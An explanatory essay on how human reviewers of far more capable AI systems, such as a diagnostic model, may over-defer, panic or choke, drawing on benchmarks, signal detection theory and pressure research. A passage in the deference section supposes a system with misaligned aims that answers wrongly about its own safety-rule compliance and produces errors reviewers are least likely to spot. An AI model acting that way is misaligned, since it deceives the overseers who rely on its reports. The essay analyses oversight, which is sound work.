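# How Facing a Seemingly Superhuman AI Affects the Judgment of Human Overseers

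## What can go wrong when a reviewer faces a system that seems far more capable?

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, a person called the overseer, or reviewer, judges what an AI system produces or does and can reject it, correct it or pass it on for further checking. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and that many people now regard it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. Oversight becomes difficult when the system does the task better than the reviewer, because the system will be right in most disagreements and the reviewer knows or believes this. Perceived capability is how able the reviewer believes the system to be, whatever its real ability. The question is whether very high perceived capability makes people review worse than they otherwise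 could, by deferring too readily, panicking or falling below their own usual standard.

In a clear example from medicine, published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft researchers compared generalist physicians with the company's diagnostic system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 80.3 percent of 325 emergency department cases. The physicians averaged 36.1 percent on the hard cases, with access to textbooks and online references, and 46.8 percent on the emergency cases. Without those references, physicians scored 22 percent on the hard cases, according to EconoTimes's *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

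*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how a case runs. The doctor or the system starts with a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals a finding only when asked for it. Another model grades the diagnosis from one to five, and a four or five counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

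The doctors and the system in this study worked separately, without reviewing each other's work. Suppose a hospital now asks one of those physicians to sign off on the system's diagnoses. Working alone, she would solve about one in three of the hard cases, while the system solves about five in six. She is there to catch the system's errors, which occur in about 51 of the 304 hard cases and 64 of the 325 emergency cases.

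In Gaube and colleagues' scheme, the reviewer monitors the system's output and intervenes when her professional judgment or an established rule calls for it. Her success depends on how detectable the errors are, how well she can identify them, and what she can do once she finds one. She does not need to be a better diagnostician than the system overall. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) described AI capabilities as "jagged" because leading systems excelled at some difficult tasks but failed at simpler ones, such as counting objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. Where that pattern holds, a reviewer who is weaker than the system overall may still be able to catch some of its errors.

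The gap between system and reviewer also varies a lot. In an emergency-room study that Semafor summarized in *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), an OpenAI model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians. In *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), epocrates advised clinicians to treat such models as adjuncts until prospective studies validate them, which would make those clinicians reviewers of the models' output.

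### Deference, panic and underperformance

Nori and colleagues describe a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, which antimicrobial drugs had not helped. Suppose the system correctly suspects a tumour but names the wrong kind, and one line of the biopsy report in her record contradicts its answer. The study's grading scale would count this as an error, because naming the wrong disease within the right general category would alter the work-up or the prognosis. Even a physician who knows how to read that line can go wrong in several ways.

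The reviewer may defer, adopting the system's answer because it is the system's instead of making her own assessment. The physician reads the biopsy line, sees that it does not fit the diagnosis, and accepts the diagnosis anyway because she thinks a system with such a record must have taken the biopsy into account. She can do this calmly, and might make the same decision the next morning and defend it to a colleague. Such deference is one way automation bias arises. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag.

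Panic, by contrast, is a hurried or defeated decision that a person makes because the situation feels lost. The physician has half written her objection when she notices how long the system's record is, and how many of its tests she would never have thought to order. She deletes the objection and signs. She could have kept her objection, since there was no deadline and a pathologist down the corridor could have settled the matter in ten minutes. It would also be panic if she hurriedly rejected the diagnosis and ordered the whole work-up again because she couldn't follow the record.

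In underperformance, the physician still relies on her own judgment, but it is worse than usual. This can happen for nearly opposite reasons. Choking is performing below one's usual level because of pressure to do well. The physician knows that the department will compare her verdicts with the system's, so she tries harder than in a routine case, reads the biopsy report four times, and misinterprets a result that she normally gets right. Psychologists have competing explanations for why extra effort would hurt performance. Effort withdrawal is trying less hard because winning, or adding anything useful, seems unlikely. The physician skims the record and never reaches the biopsy report because she expects that nothing she could find there would matter.

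In every version except the hurried rejection, the hospital's log records only that the physician accepted the diagnosis. To tell these versions apart, an investigator would need evidence such as a note of the physician's own diagnosis from before she saw the system's, and a record of how she spent her time. A sound note that she later abandoned would suggest deference, or panic if she abandoned it in a rush. A long, laboured and wrong note from someone who usually gets such cases right would suggest choking, and a blank note would suggest effort withdrawal. These signs are rough, and one person could show several of them in an afternoon. The distinction still matters in practice, because a hospital that raises the stakes to make its reviewers try harder might help those who have withdrawn effort but harm those who choke.

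### Why the acceptance rate hides the damage

The easiest number for a hospital to collect is how often its reviewers accept the system's diagnoses, but this rate doesn't show how well they judge them. It counts acceptances of correct and incorrect diagnoses together, and it likewise doesn't separate rejections of incorrect diagnoses from rejections of correct ones. Managers may therefore be mistaken if they worry about rubber-stamping when the rate rises or relax when it stays level.

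When the system is wrong and the reviewer rejects its output, that is a hit. When the system is wrong and she accepts, that is a miss. Rejecting a right output is a false alarm, and accepting a right output is a correct acceptance. Take 100 diagnoses from a system that is right in 83 of them, and two invented reviewers who each accept 80:

| Outcome | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (wrong diagnosis, rejected) | 14 | 4 |
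| Misses (wrong diagnosis, accepted) | 3 | 13 |
| False alarms (right diagnosis, rejected) | 6 | 16 |
| Correct acceptances (right diagnosis, accepted) | 77 | 67 |
| Total accepted | 80 | 80 |

Reviewer A catches most of the errors, but Reviewer B does barely better than someone picking 20 diagnoses at random, who would catch three or four. Of the 80 diagnoses that B lets through, 13 are wrong, or about 16 percent, compared with 17 percent if there had been no review. B also delays 16 patients whose diagnoses were right.

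A and B differ in discrimination, the ability to tell the system's right outputs from its wrong ones. A simple measure is the share of wrong outputs a reviewer rejects minus the share of right outputs she rejects. For A this is 14 out of 17 minus 6 out of 83, or about 75 percentage points. For B it is 4 out of 17 minus 16 out of 83, or about 4 points. A reviewer who rejects at random scores zero on average, and so does one who accepts everything. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that deals with such judgments, refines this comparison and measures a person's general readiness to say "reject" separately.

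A change in the acceptance rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose reviewer A hears how good the system is and starts accepting 90 diagnoses instead of 80. She may have dropped half her objections regardless of their merit. She would then have 7 hits, 10 misses and 3 false alarms, and her mistakes would rise from 9 to 13. Or she may have dropped her ten weakest objections, six of which were false alarms. She would then have 10 hits, 7 misses and no false alarms, and her mistakes would fall to 7. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and in medicine it can be much worse. The acceptance rate is 90 percent in both cases. It would also rise if the hospital bought a better system and A kept reviewing as well as before.

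Choking and effort withdrawal may not change the acceptance rate. A reviewer whose results shift from those in A's column to those in B's still accepts 80 diagnoses in 100, even though she has lost nearly all her usefulness. Detecting that loss requires knowing which diagnoses were right. This is easy in Microsoft's benchmark, where the case files contain the answer, but on a hospital ward the answer may come weeks later or never.

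### Difficulty, persuasion and belief

When reviewers measurably fail to tell a system's correct outputs from its incorrect ones, their beliefs about the system may not be the cause. At least two other explanations fit the same result.

The task may be too hard for the reviewer. A physician who solves 36 percent of these cases alone will miss some of the system's errors, however calm and independent she is, because she lacks the knowledge to see them. The rise from 22 to 36 percent once physicians could look things up fits this explanation, since the references supplied information and there is no reason to think they changed anyone's attitude to AI. A case that is hard to solve isn't always as hard to check, though. Someone who would never have thought of a rare disease may still notice that the proposed diagnosis conflicts with a blood test. Experiments on scalable oversight test how far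 the ability to check answers can exceed the ability to produce them. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker judge reliably evaluate a more capable AI system.

Alternatively, the system's arguments may have persuaded her. MAI-DxO's design could make it quite persuasive. Nori and colleagues describe a single language model that plays five doctors: one keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third acts as devil's advocate and looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and the remaining two watch costs and check the panel's consistency. They debate until they agree on the next step. If the hospital shows the physician a transcript, she may find that the devil's advocate has already raised her objection and that the panel has answered it. This would look like agreement among several colleagues, although one model wrote every part. It might sway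 her even if she had never heard of the system's scores and thought a junior doctor had written the transcript.

The remaining possibility is that the physician reviews worse because she believes the system is superior. This belief can come from outside the case. Microsoft announced its results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. A doctor who read that article might not have read that, as EconoTimes pointed out, Microsoft compared the tool with individual physicians rather than specialist teams, or that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare. She could easily believe the system is more capable than the evidence supports for the patient in front of her.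 Even an accurate belief could do harm if it stops her from reading the biopsy report.

The effect on human judgment of believing that an AI is superhuman is hard to isolate outside the laboratory, because the belief almost always comes with other differences. A stronger system tends to leave errors that are harder to spot, write more convincing explanations and have a better reputation. If a hospital's doctors catch fewer errors after an upgrade, the hospital cannot tell which of these is responsible.

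An experimenter could separate the effect of perceived capability from the effects of difficulty and persuasiveness. She would give two groups of physicians the same 100 diagnoses with the same supporting text, including the same 17 errors, so that difficulty and persuasiveness were equal. She would tell one group that the author is a system that far outperforms doctors, and the other that it performs about as well as a typical doctor. If the first group is worse at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones, perceived capability is the cause. If it accepts more diagnoses but tells them apart as well as the other group, the belief has changed only its readiness to object, which may or may not be a mistake.

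A similar design could compare an AI label with a human one, provided that readers can't tell from the text who wrote it. This no longer seems to be much of an obstacle for medical reasoning. *More Robust Medical Diagnoses*, an article on the diagnostic agent CaBot, reports a test in which judges were asked whether a diagnosis and its reasoning came from a human doctor or an AI system. They were right 26 percent of the time, well below chance.

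Few experiments vary only how capable the AI seems. Most studies that compare people with AI systems measure which performs better. In one such study, which Microsoft plans with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations, according to EconoTimes. That would give a hospital more evidence of how well the system performs with real patients, but not of how its doctors behave when they have to judge the system's work.

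Much of the case for worrying therefore rests on analogy from sport and games. These are useful to study because players often know exactly how strong their opponent is and face weak and strong opponents under the same rules, and in chess a computer can grade every move. But an opponent is trying to beat the player, while a system under review ordinarily isn't trying to beat the reviewer. A player must also do better than the opponent over a whole game, usually against a clock and without help, whereas a reviewer only has to find the flaw in one piece of work and can often take more time or call a colleague. If players get worse when they face someone they believe to be far stronger, that is a reason to look for the same effect in reviewers, but it gives little indication of how large the effect would be.

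## When is it a mistake to defer to a system that knows more than you?

Nobody can say that a reviewer defers too readily without some idea of how much deference would be right. Probability theory supplies a standard for the simplest case. Suppose a system and a reviewer answer the same yes/no question. The system is right with probability a and the reviewer with probability h. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They can then disagree in only two ways. Either the system is right and the reviewer is wrong, which has probability a(1 − h), or the reviewer is right and the system is wrong, which has probability h(1 − a). When they disagree, the chance that the system is right is therefore

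a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

This is more than one half whenever a is larger than h. A reviewer who knows only the two accuracies and wants as many right answers as possible should therefore adopt the system's answer in every disagreement, however small its lead in accuracy.

### A worked example with 1,000 items

Take a system that is right 95 percent of the time and a reviewer who is right 70 percent of the time, and give both the same 1,000 items. On average the results fall out like this:

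| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 665 | 285 |
| System wrong | 35 | 15 |

The reviewer and the system disagree on 320 items, and the system is right on 285 of them (about 89 percent). If the reviewer always defers, 950 of the final answers are right, compared with 700 if she always keeps her own answer. Always deferring maximises accuracy, but it catches none of the system's 50 errors.

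Suppose she instead flags every disagreement for a second look. She catches 35 of the 50 errors but also raises 285 false alarms. She misses the other 15 errors because she makes the same mistakes as the system. Nine in ten of her objections are wrong, but they still help find errors, since 320 items picked at random would contain only about 16.

Overruling the system is riskier than flagging. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) models how joint accuracy depends on how often people follow an AI's recommendations. If people always follow the AI, joint accuracy equals the AI's own. If the reviewer here overrules the system on 50 items, the final score could range from 900 to 1,000, depending on which 50 she picks.

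A reviewer needs stronger evidence than her usual judgment to justify overruling the system. Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* studies how to combine judges of unequal competence. If the judges are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best method is to multiply the odds of being right for everyone on each side and choose the side with the larger product. The system is right 95 percent of the time, which gives it odds of 19 to 1, and the reviewer is right 70 percent of the time, which gives her odds of 7 to 3. Three such reviewers who independently disagree with the system have combined odds of about 13 to 1 and should still defer, while four have odds of about 30 to 1 and should prevail. A single reviewer should prevail only if her chance of being right on that particular item is above 95 percent.

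### What the formula leaves out

Reviewers and systems often make the same errors. A blurred scan, for example, can mislead both the physician and the software. Suppose the reviewer is still right on 700 items overall but on only 15 of the 50 that the system gets wrong. She now disagrees with the system 280 times, and it is right in 265 of those cases, or 95 percent. Shared errors don't change the advice to defer, because the system is right in 250 more disagreements than she is, however the errors overlap. They do make her review less useful, since flagging disagreements now catches 15 errors instead of 35.

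Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found signs of this in ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They looked at cases in which the AI was wrong and one person, judging alone without seeing its answer, was right. A second person, who also hadn't seen the AI's answer, gave the same wrong answer as the AI 53 percent of the time.

A reviewer may also know something the system does not. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI had only the image. An opaque patch on an X-ray may be pus from pneumonia, but if the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more likely. The researchers scored each reading against the pooled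 opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their readings on average. The predictions improved readings when the AI was highly confident but made them worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history did improve the readings. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same image. People who have useful information that the system lacks therefore have a reason to depart from its answer, but they can still combine that information badly with the system's output.

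*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes a similar failure in forecasts of product demand. People tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using much the same weights whether or not they knew something valuable about the product. So they followed the algorithm too closely when they had good private information and not closely enough when they had none. This raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

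The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich point out that a group weighing its members' opinions should consider how much harm each kind of error does, such as convicting an innocent defendant or acquitting a guilty one. In the 1,000-item example, flagging every disagreement catches 35 errors and raises 285 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about eight times the harm of a false alarm. If a colleague can settle each flagged item in ten minutes, the checks take about 53 hours. That is about an hour and a half for each error found, which is worth spending to catch a missed cancer but not a poor film recommendation.

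This ratio gets worse as the system improves. With a system that is right 99 percent of the time, the same reviewer would catch 7 errors and raise 297 false alarms, about 42 for each catch. Her judgment would be as good as before, but she would have to tolerate being wrong almost every time she objected.

Past accuracy may also be a poor guide to the item at hand. The 95 percent figure typically comes from items where nothing in the system's training favoured a wrong answer. Suppose that training has left a system with aims that differ from ours, and that those aims are relevant to 10 items in the 1,000, such as questions about whether the system kept to its own safety rules. If it is right on only one in ten of these, the chance that it is right when the reviewer disagrees drops from 89 percent to under 5 on those items. Its overall record would barely show the problem, since getting all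 ten wrong would lower its accuracy by only one percentage point. These numbers are invented, and the reviewer's 70 percent may be too high for such items, because a capable system with such aims might produce exactly the errors she is least likely to notice.

### Do people defer as much as they should?

In many experiments people defer less than the formula recommends. In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, people disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases, and the AI was right in roughly 21 of every 34 disagreements. People switched to the AI's answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. They ended up with about 18 right answers in every 34 disagreements, but would have had 21 if they had always switched. Part of that loss comes from following advice too rarely, and part from failing to tell good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic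 Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates the two by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task.

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use a machine's advice. MIT's *How we really judge AI* traces the idea to an influential 2015 paper, which found that people forgive errors by AI less readily than errors by humans. Logg, Minson and Moore's *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) found the opposite tendency in six experiments. Lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm.

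Perceived capability helps to reconcile these results. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, found that people favoured AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a decision tailored to the individual. They favoured AI by a modest 0.27 standard deviations in those situations, and favoured humans by 0.50 in all others. The preference for AI was also stronger in what people said than in what they did, so a reviewer may sincerely say that a system is better than she is and still overrule it too often.

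People paired with a better system usually score somewhere between what they and the system would score alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People assisted by AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

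One experiment in the meta-analysis shows both patterns. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with help, while the AI alone again scored 73 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, the people who most need to know when the system is wrong will have trouble telling. The experiments predate today's systems, which beat people at many more tasks, so more reviewers now do work where a person with AI help tends to do worse than the AI alone.

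*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports a newer experiment that shows in detail how this happens. Each of the 1,501 participants, all in the United States, judged 30 statements as true or false. They saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for every correct answer. The researchers had adjusted the estimates so that, for example, about 80 percent of statements marked "80 percent" were true, and told participants that the estimates were reliable in this sense.

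Participants were right 73.5 percent of the time, about as often as the AI, which scored 73.3 percent. They did better than the AI when it was unsure. When it estimated a probability of 50 percent, they were right 62 percent of the time. When it put the probability below about 33 percent or above about 69 percent, they would have done better by copying it, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's underuse of the AI's estimates would add only 0.1. The radiologists showed the reverse pattern, and the researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice.

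Yet the same participants spent about 40 percent less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50 percent. The measured damage to the quality of their own information was small, and someone paid per correct answer has good reason to save effort where the AI is probably right. Saving effort this way is riskier for an overseer, because she will examine the system's confident errors only briefly. People can therefore rely too much on the system when deciding how carefully to check a statement, even if they give its rating too little weight in their answers.

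In the 2026 revision, the researchers used these results to predict how people would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model. With web search, Sol alone classified 86.4 percent of statements correctly. Predicted accuracy was 83.0 percent if people made every final decision while seeing Sol's estimates. It was 86.7 percent if people decided only the 13.9 percent of statements on which they were expected to beat Sol, and Sol decided the rest. These predictions assume that people respond to a stated probability the same way regardless of which model gives it. Believing that the newer model is superhuman could change their response, but the experiment did not vary that belief.

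### Should reviewers promise in advance to defer?

Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that the near-universal demand for human oversight of AI is mistaken. He thinks people oversee AI badly because they mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so they follow its advice least when it would help them most. He concludes that decision makers who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to deferring to the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. If they don't, he argues, third parties may make the commitment for them. He limits this argument to some situations.

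The argument applies directly to the formula's exception for a reviewer who is more than 95 percent sure of a particular item. If her certainty is unreliable, using the exception will reduce accuracy. The fact-checking experiment gives Himmelreich some support. Of the statements that participants called definitely true, 16 percent were false, and of those they called definitely false, 29 percent were true. Someone who is right 84 percent of the time when she feels certain should still defer to a system that is right 95 percent of the time. But the participants were more accurate than the AI where it was unsure, which favours a promise to defer only when the system is confident.

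The main reply to Himmelreich is that oversight exists to catch rare failures, not to raise average accuracy. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) likewise makes reducing risk the central objective, and it requires an effective overseer to have enough causal power over the system and its effects. A reviewer who promises to accept every answer gives up that power. In the 1,000-item example, she would accept the 950 right answers but also all 50 errors, including any that could kill someone.

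Himmelreich could respond that people who misjudge which cases are hard will also flag the wrong ones. In the example, 285 of the 320 flags are wrong, but the other 35 identify real errors. His objection is much stronger if every flag replaces the system's answer with the reviewer's, because accuracy then falls from 95 to 70 percent. The value of flagging therefore depends largely on whether someone more reliable than the reviewer can check the flagged cases. If so, a hospital could adopt the system's diagnosis by default and still ask its physicians to record every disagreement.

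A reviewer's promise to defer to the system is hardest to defend in cases where the system's aims may differ from ours. She would base the promise on the system's record in ordinary cases, which is little evidence of how it will behave in these. The promise would also oblige her to accept the system's answer even when her disagreement was strong evidence that something had gone wrong.

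## Why do skilled people perform worse under pressure?

A reviewer who is right 70 percent of the time on an ordinary day may be right less often when a lot depends on her answer. Psychologists call this choking. They have studied it for decades, mostly in students and athletes, and have two main explanations. According to distraction accounts, worry draws people's attention away from the task. According to self-monitoring accounts, also called explicit monitoring accounts, pressure makes people pay too much attention to what they are doing. The two accounts predict trouble in different tasks, so it matters which one fits an overseer's work.

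### Worry and self-consciousness

Distraction affects working memory, the small mental store that holds information while a person uses it, such as the digit carried in a sum. Someone who fears the consequences of failing starts to worry, often in words. The psychologist Sian Beilock gave the example "Oh no, I can't screw up" in Live Science's *Smart People Choke Under Pressure*. The worry takes up working memory needed for the intermediate steps of the problem, so the person loses a digit or skips a step. Distraction should therefore do the most harm on problems with many steps and little harm when the person knows the answer by heart, because recalling it takes little working memory.

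Self-monitoring disrupts skills that practice has made automatic. An experienced golfer doesn't normally think about each part of her stroke. Under pressure, she becomes anxious to do it correctly and tries to control her grip and backswing separately. This turns one smooth movement into a series of steps, which is slower and adds a chance of error at each transition. A beginner already has to think about each step, so the extra attention should not harm her performance.

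*Choking Under Pressure* (DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier study of expert baseball players in a batting simulator. Under pressure, the players batted worse but got better at judging whether the bat was moving up or down at a given moment. Apparently, they were monitoring their swing more closely, and the added attention made it worse.

An older paper with the same main title, *Choking Under Pressure* (Baumeister, 1984), provided early experimental support for the self-monitoring explanation. In three of its six experiments, people performed worse when their attention was drawn to the process of performing. The other three applied pressure through implicit competition, a cash incentive or an audience, and performance worsened in a similar way. This would be expected if pressure works by turning attention inward, but it doesn't prove that it does. Baumeister also found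 that habitually self-conscious people choked less than others, perhaps because they were used to performing in that state.

### Golf putts and arithmetic

*When Performance Fails* (Beilock, 2003) reprints experiments, first published in 2001, in which Beilock and Thomas Carr tested the two accounts against each other. They had 54 people make 270 practice putts each. A third practised normally. Another third listened for a target word in a recording while they putted, which got them used to distraction. The rest putted in front of a video camera and were told that golf teachers would review the film, which got them used to feeling self-conscious. Everyone then took 18 putts without pressure and 18 with money at stake.

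Practicing with distraction didn't protect people from choking, as it should have if distraction were the cause. Both the group that trained normally and the group that trained with distraction putted less accurately once money was at stake. The group that trained on camera did slightly better, by a margin that could be chance (p < 0.09). In a second experiment, 32 novices putted better under pressure after only 27 practice putts. After another 225, pressure hurt those who had trained with distraction but again helped those who had trained on camera. The self-monitoring explanation fits well with pressure helping beginners and then hurting the same people once they are skilled.

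Mental tasks gave different results. Beilock and Carr also tested alphabet arithmetic, in which people check statements such as "A + 2 = C" by counting through the alphabet. No group choked under pressure; all were about 95 percent accurate and answered faster than before. The task may have needed too little working memory for pressure to disrupt it. For her dissertation, Beilock used modular arithmetic, in which a person subtracts one number from another and decides whether a third number divides the result exactly. Pressure harmed performance only on the hardest problems, such as two-digit subtractions with borrowing, and only when those problems were unfamiliar. It did no harm on hard problems that people had practised 50 times, which is what the distraction account predicts.

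*When High-Powered People Fail* (Beilock and Carr, 2005) found that pressure harmed only people with a large working memory capacity, and only on the most demanding problems. According to a news report quoted in Isegoria's *Smart People Choke Under Pressure*, 93 undergraduates took a 24-problem mathematics test, then took it again after hearing that a better score would earn their team cash and that mathematics professors were evaluating them. The high-capacity students did substantially better the first time, but under pressure they fell to the level of the low-capacity students, whose scores did not change.

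In *Choking under pressure and working memory capacity* (2006), Gimmig, Huguet and colleagues found the same pattern in fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and traced it to anxiety. In a later replication described in The Psychologist, the only people who choked were those with high working memory capacity and poor control of their attention.

### Which pressure harms which task

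The students in the 2005 experiment faced a cash reward and an expert audience at once. DeCaro and colleagues separated these two pressures. They had 130 students learn by trial and error to sort pictures of coloured symbols into two categories. Some categories followed a rule that is easy to put into words, such as "red symbols go in A". People find such a rule by testing one hypothesis after another, which takes working memory. Other categories depended on a combination of three features that is so hard to put into words that people learn it best through practice, without an explicit rule.

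After a first round without pressure, students in the outcome-pressure group heard that they and a partner would each earn a bonus only if both improved by 20 percent, and that the partner had already done so. Students in the monitoring-pressure group worked while an experimenter filmed them, supposedly for students and professors to watch. The two groups felt about equally pressured but did worse on different tasks. The table shows the change in how many attempts people needed to learn the categories, on a logarithmic scale. A positive number means slower learning.

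| Category type | No pressure | Outcome pressure | Monitoring pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to state as a rule | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Hard to state as a rule | 0.03 | −0.11 | 0.19 |

Only the 0.16 and the 0.19 differ reliably from zero. The students who learned more slowly on camera had shifted towards using explicit rules, which work badly in that task. In another experiment, 65 students practised a repeating sequence of key presses and became about 10 percent faster on it than on random keys. Being filmed cut that advantage to 5 percent, while the offer of money made no difference.

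DeCaro and colleagues also tried to counteract outcome pressure by asking people to think about how they would sort each picture and rate their confidence before answering. With this prompt, pressure no longer reliably slowed the learning of easily stated rules. But only 15 people took part in that test, and they still learned somewhat more slowly than without pressure.

Most reviewing is more like finding a rule than putting a golf ball. A physician who checks an AI system's diagnosis must keep a biopsy result in mind while she compares it with the proposed disease, a rival disease and the treatments that have already failed. Distraction is therefore the more likely cause of choking. Some parts of her work may be more like sorting things into categories that people learn without a rule. An experienced radiologist may sense that a scan looks wrong before she can explain why, and filming her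 or making her justify each impression as she forms it might disrupt that sense. Both points are extrapolations, since nobody in these experiments was reviewing an AI system's work.

Pressure can also change how people approach a problem. Beilock and DeCaro (2007) found that under pressure, people with high working memory capacity switched to the simpler strategies used by people with low capacity, which helped on problems where the simple strategy was best. For a reviewer, the simplest strategy is to accept the system's answer. Pressure could therefore lead a reviewer who fully intended to check the answer to accept it instead, which would look like deference.

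### Chess players who start behind

The stakes in these experiments were a few dollars. *Cognitive performance in competitive environments* (González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta, 2016) looked for psychological effects among chess professionals by using a random draw that is part of the rules. Two players meet in a match of typically six to ten games and alternate colours, and the draw decides who has White in the first game. White moves first and has an advantage. In the paper's match data, White won 30 percent of the games, Black won 17 percent, and the rest were draws. Both players have White equally often, but the one who starts with Black is more likely to be behind during the match.

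The researchers first looked at 197 matches between players rated above 2,500, roughly grandmaster strength, and no more than 100 points apart. The player who started with White won 57.4 percent of them. With so few matches, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from just above 50 to about 64 percent. The share was 62 percent when both players were rated above 2,600, and 67 percent in World Championship matches. Strategy alone should slightly favour the other player, because a player who is behind can take more risks to catch up. González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta therefore attribute the gap to the psychological effect of trailing, which may involve discouragement as much as worry.

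The effect was clear only in the quarter of matches where the players' ratings were closest. It was not statistically significant in the other three quarters, or in matches where the players were more than 100 rating points apart. In *How psychological effects impact cognitive performance in competitive environments* (2018), Palacios-Huerta explains that Magnus Carlsen, then the world's top player, would beat him no matter who started with White.

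This doesn't fit well with the idea that people perform worse and worse as their opponent gets stronger. A psychological handicap can decide a close match, but a much weaker player would lose anyway. The gaps in the main sample were also small. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 100 points higher is expected to score about 64 percent of the available points, far from superhuman dominance. The study also covered matches with larger gaps, but it excluded matches against computers.

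The results also don't show that weaker players keep their composure. González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta recorded who won matches, not how well each person played. A player might make far more mistakes than usual against a much stronger opponent, and the result would be the same defeat. Those extra mistakes matter for an overseer because each one can let an error through. Measuring them requires move-by-move data from games against dominant opponents. It is also uncertain whether the effect fades as the rating gap grows, since the researchers' regressions found no significant link between that gap and the benefit of starting with White.

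### People who don't choke, and the size of the effect

Ruhr University Bochum's *Nerves of Steel or Arm of Iron* (2024) describes studies by the economist Christoph Bühren, who found choking in football, basketball, tennis and slalom skiing but not in handball. He and Marvin Gabriel analysed penalty throws by 236 players in the top three German leagues. Both women and men were more accurate in the decisive phase of a match, especially when their team was level or behind. This could also be because goalkeepers lose their nerve, though Bühren notes that most people think the pressure is on the thrower.

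Pressure can also help one part of a performance and harm another. Bühren and Jung compared German football matches with and without spectators during the pandemic. With spectators present, home teams ran and sprinted more, but their passes and shots were less precise. Even top athletes don't always withstand pressure. The world's 50 best tennis players seem to maintain their performance on crucial points, but Zhao (2024) found in *Choking under pressure in Elite Recurve Archery* that elite archers shot worse on the last, decisive arrow of a set than on the first two.

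These results don't establish a typical size for the choking effect. *An experimental paradigm to manipulate physiological arousal using consecutive successes* (2025) describes findings on pressure and performance as inconsistent, perhaps partly because most studies compare pressure with no pressure without testing levels in between. The 2023 review *Under pressure* notes that most research has focused on people who do worse under pressure, which could make choking seem more common than it is.

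Laboratory pressure may also be too weak. Yamada, Tsutsui and Kudo (2026), in *Fragile streak goals elicit multimodal pressure responses and late-stage performance decline*, had 44 people hold a cursor on a target by pressing with a finger. Half needed 100 successes in total. The others needed ten in a row, and any failure reset their count to zero. In the streak group, heart rate and pupil size rose as the streak grew, and performance dropped at each person's longest streak. The other group showed no reliable drop. However, people with the strongest signs of pressure did not reliably have the largest drops in performance. A reviewer whose long clean record would be worthless after one missed error is in a similar position to the streak group.

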